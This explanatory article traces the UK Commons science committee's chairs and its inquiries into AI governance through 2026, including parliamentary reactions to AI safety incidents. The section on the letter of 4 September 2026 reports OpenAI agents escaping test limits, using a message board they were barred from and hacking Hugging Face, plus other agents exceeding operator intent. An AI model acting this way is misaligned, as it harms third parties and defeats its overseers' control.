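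Clark's committee was also sceptical of the government's plan for a new agency to fund high-risk research, which it called "a brand in search of a product" in February 2021. The government went ahead and created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is now one of the bodies the committee questions.

Clark's time as chair was interrupted when Johnson brought him back into the cabinet as Levelling Up Secretary on 7 July 2022, the day Johnson announced his resignation. The chair was formally vacant from 13 July. Clark lost his cabinet post on 6 September, when Liz Truss became Prime Minister, but did not return to the chair until 11 October. He was still chair when the committee took on scrutiny of DSIT in 2023, and he left Parliament at the 2024 election.

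**Chi Onwurah** (Labour, since September 2024) is a chartered engineer with more than 20 years in industry, and has represented a Newcastle constituency since 2010. She was shadow science minister before the 2024 election, but Keir Starmer made Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, science minister in government. The House elected her chair on 11 September 2024. She had sat on the committee for about two months in 2020.

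One of her first projects was Under the Microscope, a call for ideas that the committee launched in December 2024. UK Parliament's *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026) reports that more than 300 people and organisations replied, including schools, and that common themes included health systems and scientific skills. The committee invited several researchers to pitch their ideas in person, and the pitches led to an inquiry into low-energy computing. Other suggestions informed its work on online harms and health innovation. The committee did not publish the full results until October 2026.

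The science diplomacy report of July 2026 came from a more conventional inquiry. The committee examined how Britain should use research to support its foreign policy, security and economic growth, with health, quantum technology and space as test cases. It held five public sessions and received over 50 written submissions. It found that the government had no coherent strategy and that its approach to international agreements was "opportunistic". According to UK Parliament's record, Onwurah told the House that a fund meant to attract scientists from abroad, including those affected by cuts in the United States, had announced only 18 recruits by June. The fund did not cover the large upfront costs that researchers face when they move. The committee asked for a published strategy with clear criteria for choosing partners. Much of this work belonged to DSIT, which ceased to exist later that month.

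### Chairs from the governing party and from other parties

Miller and Lamb came from parties outside government, while the other four belonged to the governing party. Miller and Lamb each served for the whole parliament in which they were elected, but Blackwood and Clark left to become ministers. Each departure left the committee without an elected chair for about three months. Opposition leaders can recruit chairs too. Yvette Cooper gave up the Home Affairs Committee in 2021 to become shadow home secretary. But a Prime Minister has far more jobs to offer, and can remove a critical chair by promoting them.

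This pattern matches what Holden Bates told the Procedure Committee about chairs' careers. Traditionally, MPs chaired a committee near the end of their careers, as Miller and Lamb did. He has also noticed newer MPs using the post as a step towards office, as Blackwood did, and senior politicians holding it while out of favour, as Clark did.

There is little sign that opposition chairs produced harsher reports. The harshest report of the period, on the pandemic, came from two committees with Conservative chairs under a Conservative government. Onwurah, a Labour MP, has criticised a Labour government over digital services and the end of DSIT. Under Miller, a Labour chair during the coalition, the committee attacked the closure of the Forensic Science Service. But six of its eleven members belonged to the governing parties, so the report could not have passed if they had all opposed it.

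Six chairs are too few to prove much, and each worked with a different government and a different set of members. Criticism may also carry more weight when it comes from the government's own side, because ministers cannot easily dismiss it as party politics. Even so, neither the pandemic report nor the forensic science report could reverse what the government had already done. Lamb's party had twelve MPs, yet a national research integrity committee was set up after his committee asked for one.

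## What the committee has done about artificial intelligence

The committee first reported on artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2016, when its formal remit covered only GO-Science. It has since completed three more inquiries into AI or the algorithms behind online services, one of which produced two reports.

| Report | Published | Formal remit | Chair | Government reply published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
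| Robotics and artificial intelligence | 12 October 2016 | GO-Science | Tania Mathias (acting) | 16 January 2017 |
| Algorithms in decision-making | 23 May 2018 | GO-Science | Norman Lamb | 10 September 2018 |
| Governance of AI, interim report | 31 August 2023 | DSIT | Greg Clark | 16 November 2023 |
| Governance of AI, final report | 28 May 2024 | DSIT | Greg Clark | 10 January 2025 |
| Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms | July 2025 | DSIT | Chi Onwurah | October 2025 |

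None of these replies appeared within the customary two months.

### Robotics and algorithms, 2016 to 2018

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its first inquiry into AI in March 2016. According to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), it did so because members had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Three members visited Google DeepMind, the London laboratory whose AlphaGo program had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. Nicola Blackwood left the chair before the report was ready, so Mathias presided when five members agreed the text on 13 September. The committee published it a week before Stephen Metcalfe became chair.

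The committee thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole sector. It wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to set principles for AI and advise ministers on any need for legal limits. Lawyers, philosophers and members of the public would sit on it alongside computer scientists. The committee also criticised ministers for not setting up the robotics leadership council they had promised in March 2015. Hardly any of this was GO-Science's responsibility. The business department was responsible for robotics policy and gave the committee written evidence.

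UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* shows that the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission within days, and that the government published its reply in January. The Royal Society (2017), which was running a project on data governance with the British Academy, welcomed the reply's indication that ministers would draw on expert advice about principles and regulation. The government never created the commission. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with a similar advisory role but inside government.

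Lamb's committee tried to give the new centre its first tasks, asking it to examine bias in algorithms and how people could challenge decisions that affect them, such as the refusal of a mortgage (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Committee sets the agenda for new algorithmic ethics agency*, 2018). *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude* (Trendall, 2018) reported that the committee also wanted departments to publish where and how they used algorithms, and a minister to oversee that use. The committee asked the government to consider a legally enforceable "right to explanation" for people affected by a machine's decision. Liz Kendall, who later became the last Secretary of State at DSIT, was one of the members behind these recommendations.

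UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry* lists a letter about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that Lamb sent on 10 July 2018 to Jeremy Wright, who had become Culture Secretary the day before. The government replied to the report in September. In 2021 it introduced a standard form on which public bodies could describe the algorithms they used, and in 2024 it said that all departments would have to use it. This was close to what the committee had asked for, but the centre had also called for more openness in 2020, after its own review of bias. The committee may have helped to prompt the centre to consider the idea, but it cannot claim sole credit.

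### Governance of AI, 2022 to 2025

The committee's longest AI inquiry opened on 20 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee's formal remit was then still to scrutinise GO-Science. By the time it reported, it was scrutinising the newly created DSIT, which had an AI policy that members could examine. In March 2023 DSIT proposed that existing regulators should apply five principles to AI within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge decisions. It did not plan a new law or regulator.

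The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) appeared two months before Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It set out twelve challenges that any system of governance would have to meet:

- bias
- privacy
- misrepresentation, such as faked images and voices
- access to data
- access to computing power
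- the "black box" problem, that nobody can fully explain how some models reach their results
- whether developers should publish their models' code
- copyright
- legal liability for harm
- the effect on jobs
- international coordination
- the possibility that AI could threaten human life on a large scale

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Clark, broadly agreed with the government about relying on existing regulators, but it wanted a law to support them. It warned that ministers would have to introduce the law in the next session of Parliament, because an election was likely in 2024. The committee feared that the European Union and the United States would otherwise set the rules. It gave the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which other countries found hard to depart from once it was established.

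The King's Speech of 7 November 2023 disappointed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee by not including a bill on AI governance. The next day the committee put 103 questions to Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, then the DSIT director general for digital technologies. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* records the government's formal reply on 16 November and an exchange of letters between Clark and the Secretary of State that month. A committee with a departmental remit could expect this sort of access, including to the official in charge of the policy, but the questioning did not produce a bill.

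Sunak called the election on 22 May 2024, and the committee agreed the text of its final report the next day. It published the report on 28 May. Parliament was dissolved two days later, which ended the committee, as PPA's *New report* (2024) noted. The members knew that the ministers they had been questioning might never respond, so they addressed their recommendations to whoever was in government after the election.

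The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's advice on legislation had become more cautious. In 2023 it had given ministers a deadline. Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable*, a law firm's summary, says that in 2024 the committee recommended a law if the existing approach proved insufficient, with lessons from other countries and clearer rules on liability. It left ministers to judge when that point had been reached, but asked the government to publish its analysis of gaps in regulators' powers, which would have helped outsiders to judge too. The committee also worried that British regulators had too little money compared with the companies they were supposed to oversee.

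The final report was more pointed about the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which the government had set up in 2023. At the Bletchley summit, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports the committee's finding that the institute could not get access to some of the models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

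Onwurah's committee published the government's reply as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2025), more than seven months after the report. Because of the election, a Labour government was replying to advice about Conservative policy, and the committee that had given the advice no longer existed. Labour had promised in its manifesto binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, which was firmer than anything in the final report. The government had not passed such a law by November 2026.

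### Misinformation and algorithms, 2025

The riots of summer 2024 led Onwurah's committee to examine AI. The riots followed false claims online about the identity of the attacker who had killed three girls in Southport. In its July 2025 report, the committee concluded that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the spread of those claims even if it had been fully in force. The Act deals mainly with illegal content and content harmful to children, and much misinformation is neither. The committee blamed social media companies' business models, because advertising rewards content that holds people's attention and recommendation algorithms then promote it.

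The committee wanted platforms to reduce the reach of content that fact-checkers had found false, and to let users reset the data that algorithms held about them. It also called for legislation to cover generative AI, which produces text and images, and for stronger oversight of online advertising. The government agreed with much of the committee's account of the problems but did not commit to new laws on generative AI, arguing that the Act already covered many of these services. Onwurah found the reply complacent. DSIT was then responsible for the Act, so she could at least press its ministers about it.

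### The letter of 4 September 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence. In this letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies had to report such incidents and how confident ministers were in developers' pre-release testing. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal requirements.

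Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the House that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported incidents over the summer in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. He cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He was addressing all MPs, not replying to the committee. On 18 September, the deadline Onwurah had set, another minister told her that Narayan would answer the AI safety questions separately.

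That minister, Chris McDonald, replied in full to the other half of her letter, which was about Clifford. Clifford, whom the committee had questioned in 2023, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), much of whose work involves AI, and was about to take a global lobbying job at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made before agreeing that he could hold both roles.

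McDonald (2026) explained that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The appointment became public on 2 September. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, but he would stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald had also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's rules on conflicts of interest.

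Clifford resigned two days after Onwurah's letter and four days after the news broke, writing that he did not want his new role to "distract" from ARIA's work. The letter may have added to the pressure on him, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the publicity. After the resignation, Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Her persistence had a clearer effect on what the public learned. McDonald's reply to her letter and to the further questions she raised on 7 September showed that officials had been content for Clifford to hold both posts until the arrangement became public.

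### Other committees take up AI regulation

On 14 September, the day the Commons was due to restore the science committee's old remit, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill. The joint committee has up to six members from each House and may consider human rights in any area of policy. It had taken evidence at ten sessions since July 2025. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it also recommended a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. It argued that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems.

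The Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, was also interested in AI well before its remit grew. On 8 July 2026, the day the science committee questioned Kendall, Byrne's committee questioned Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, about AI and jobs, even though DSIT was outside its formal remit.

On 16 September, soon after the committee became the BIST Committee, Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied within a week that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any. The day before his reply, the committee had published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including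 whether safety testing before release should be compulsory and whether firms would accept a duty to report serious incidents.

At the hearing on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee put their evidence to the four companies immediately afterwards, and finished with the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Constantin (2026) reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that OpenAI told MPs "I cannot assure the committee" that there would be no more incidents. Byrne said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

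Five weeks later, on 18 November, his committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* pointed out that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI (the most capable models) and identified ten gaps. For example, ministers have no legal power to inspect a model or halt its release, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. The committee made recommendations on each gap and argued for combining several approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. In 2024 the science committee had advised legislation if the voluntary approach proved insufficient, and the BIST Committee had now decided that the voluntary approach was insufficient.

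Byrne has since asked Anthropic to voluntarily share the full version of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic refused, citing commercially sensitive material. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked on 4 December for a copy in confidence within a week.

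### Who examines the AI Security Institute

Until July 2026 the institute clearly fell to the science committee to examine, because it was part of DSIT, which the committee examined. In 2024 Clark's committee used that position to expose problems with access to models. In January 2025 Kyle, then the DSIT Secretary, sent Onwurah the final International AI Safety Report before its publication (Kyle, 2025). The following month he changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", as Professional Security Magazine's *AI safety report* records.

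When Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, he assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office. The science committee's formal remit was still DSIT until September, so for several weeks it covered an abolished department but not the Cabinet Office. Since September its remit has covered only GO-Science. The BIST Committee does not examine the Cabinet Office either. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, whose usual subjects are the civil service and the constitution, normally does.

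In practice the BIST Committee has taken the lead. It has a formal route to the minister, because Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, and the institute accepted the committee's invitation in October. The science committee could also invite the institute, since it has long examined science in any department. Neither committee has the automatic claim that the science committee had before. The change has also caused confusion elsewhere. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) appeared on 30 November on a page that still described the institute as part of DSIT. In *AI and copyright* (House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2026), the committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, had to ask which minister was now responsible for copyright, one of the twelve challenges from 2023.

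The institute needs scrutiny because it still depends on companies' goodwill. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. The science committee had raised this problem more than two years earlier.

### When a government does what a committee advised

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee and set out four principles for AI. Humans should be able to control it at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' safety work, and AI should be used for good. In their exchange, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne told him that the principles echoed many of those in the BIST Committee's report, published twelve days earlier.

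Burnham's principles do resemble the conclusions of Byrne's committee, particularly on incident reporting and independent checks. But when Burnham explained where his principles came from, he cited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and a letter he had received the day before from the institute's directors, who warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute had also given evidence to the committee, so the Prime Minister and the MPs may have reached similar conclusions because they had heard from the same people.

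A later policy can match a report's recommendation without having been caused by it. The case for influence is stronger if ministers had rejected the idea before the report, or if they adopt a detail that nobody else had proposed. Incident reporting meets neither condition, since Onwurah had asked about it in September and the human rights committee had also been pressing for regulation. A committee may also have had an effect without being credited, because ministers and officials read reports that they never mention. The BIST Committee's most demanding proposals were for legal powers over developers, and Burnham's four principles included no such powers.
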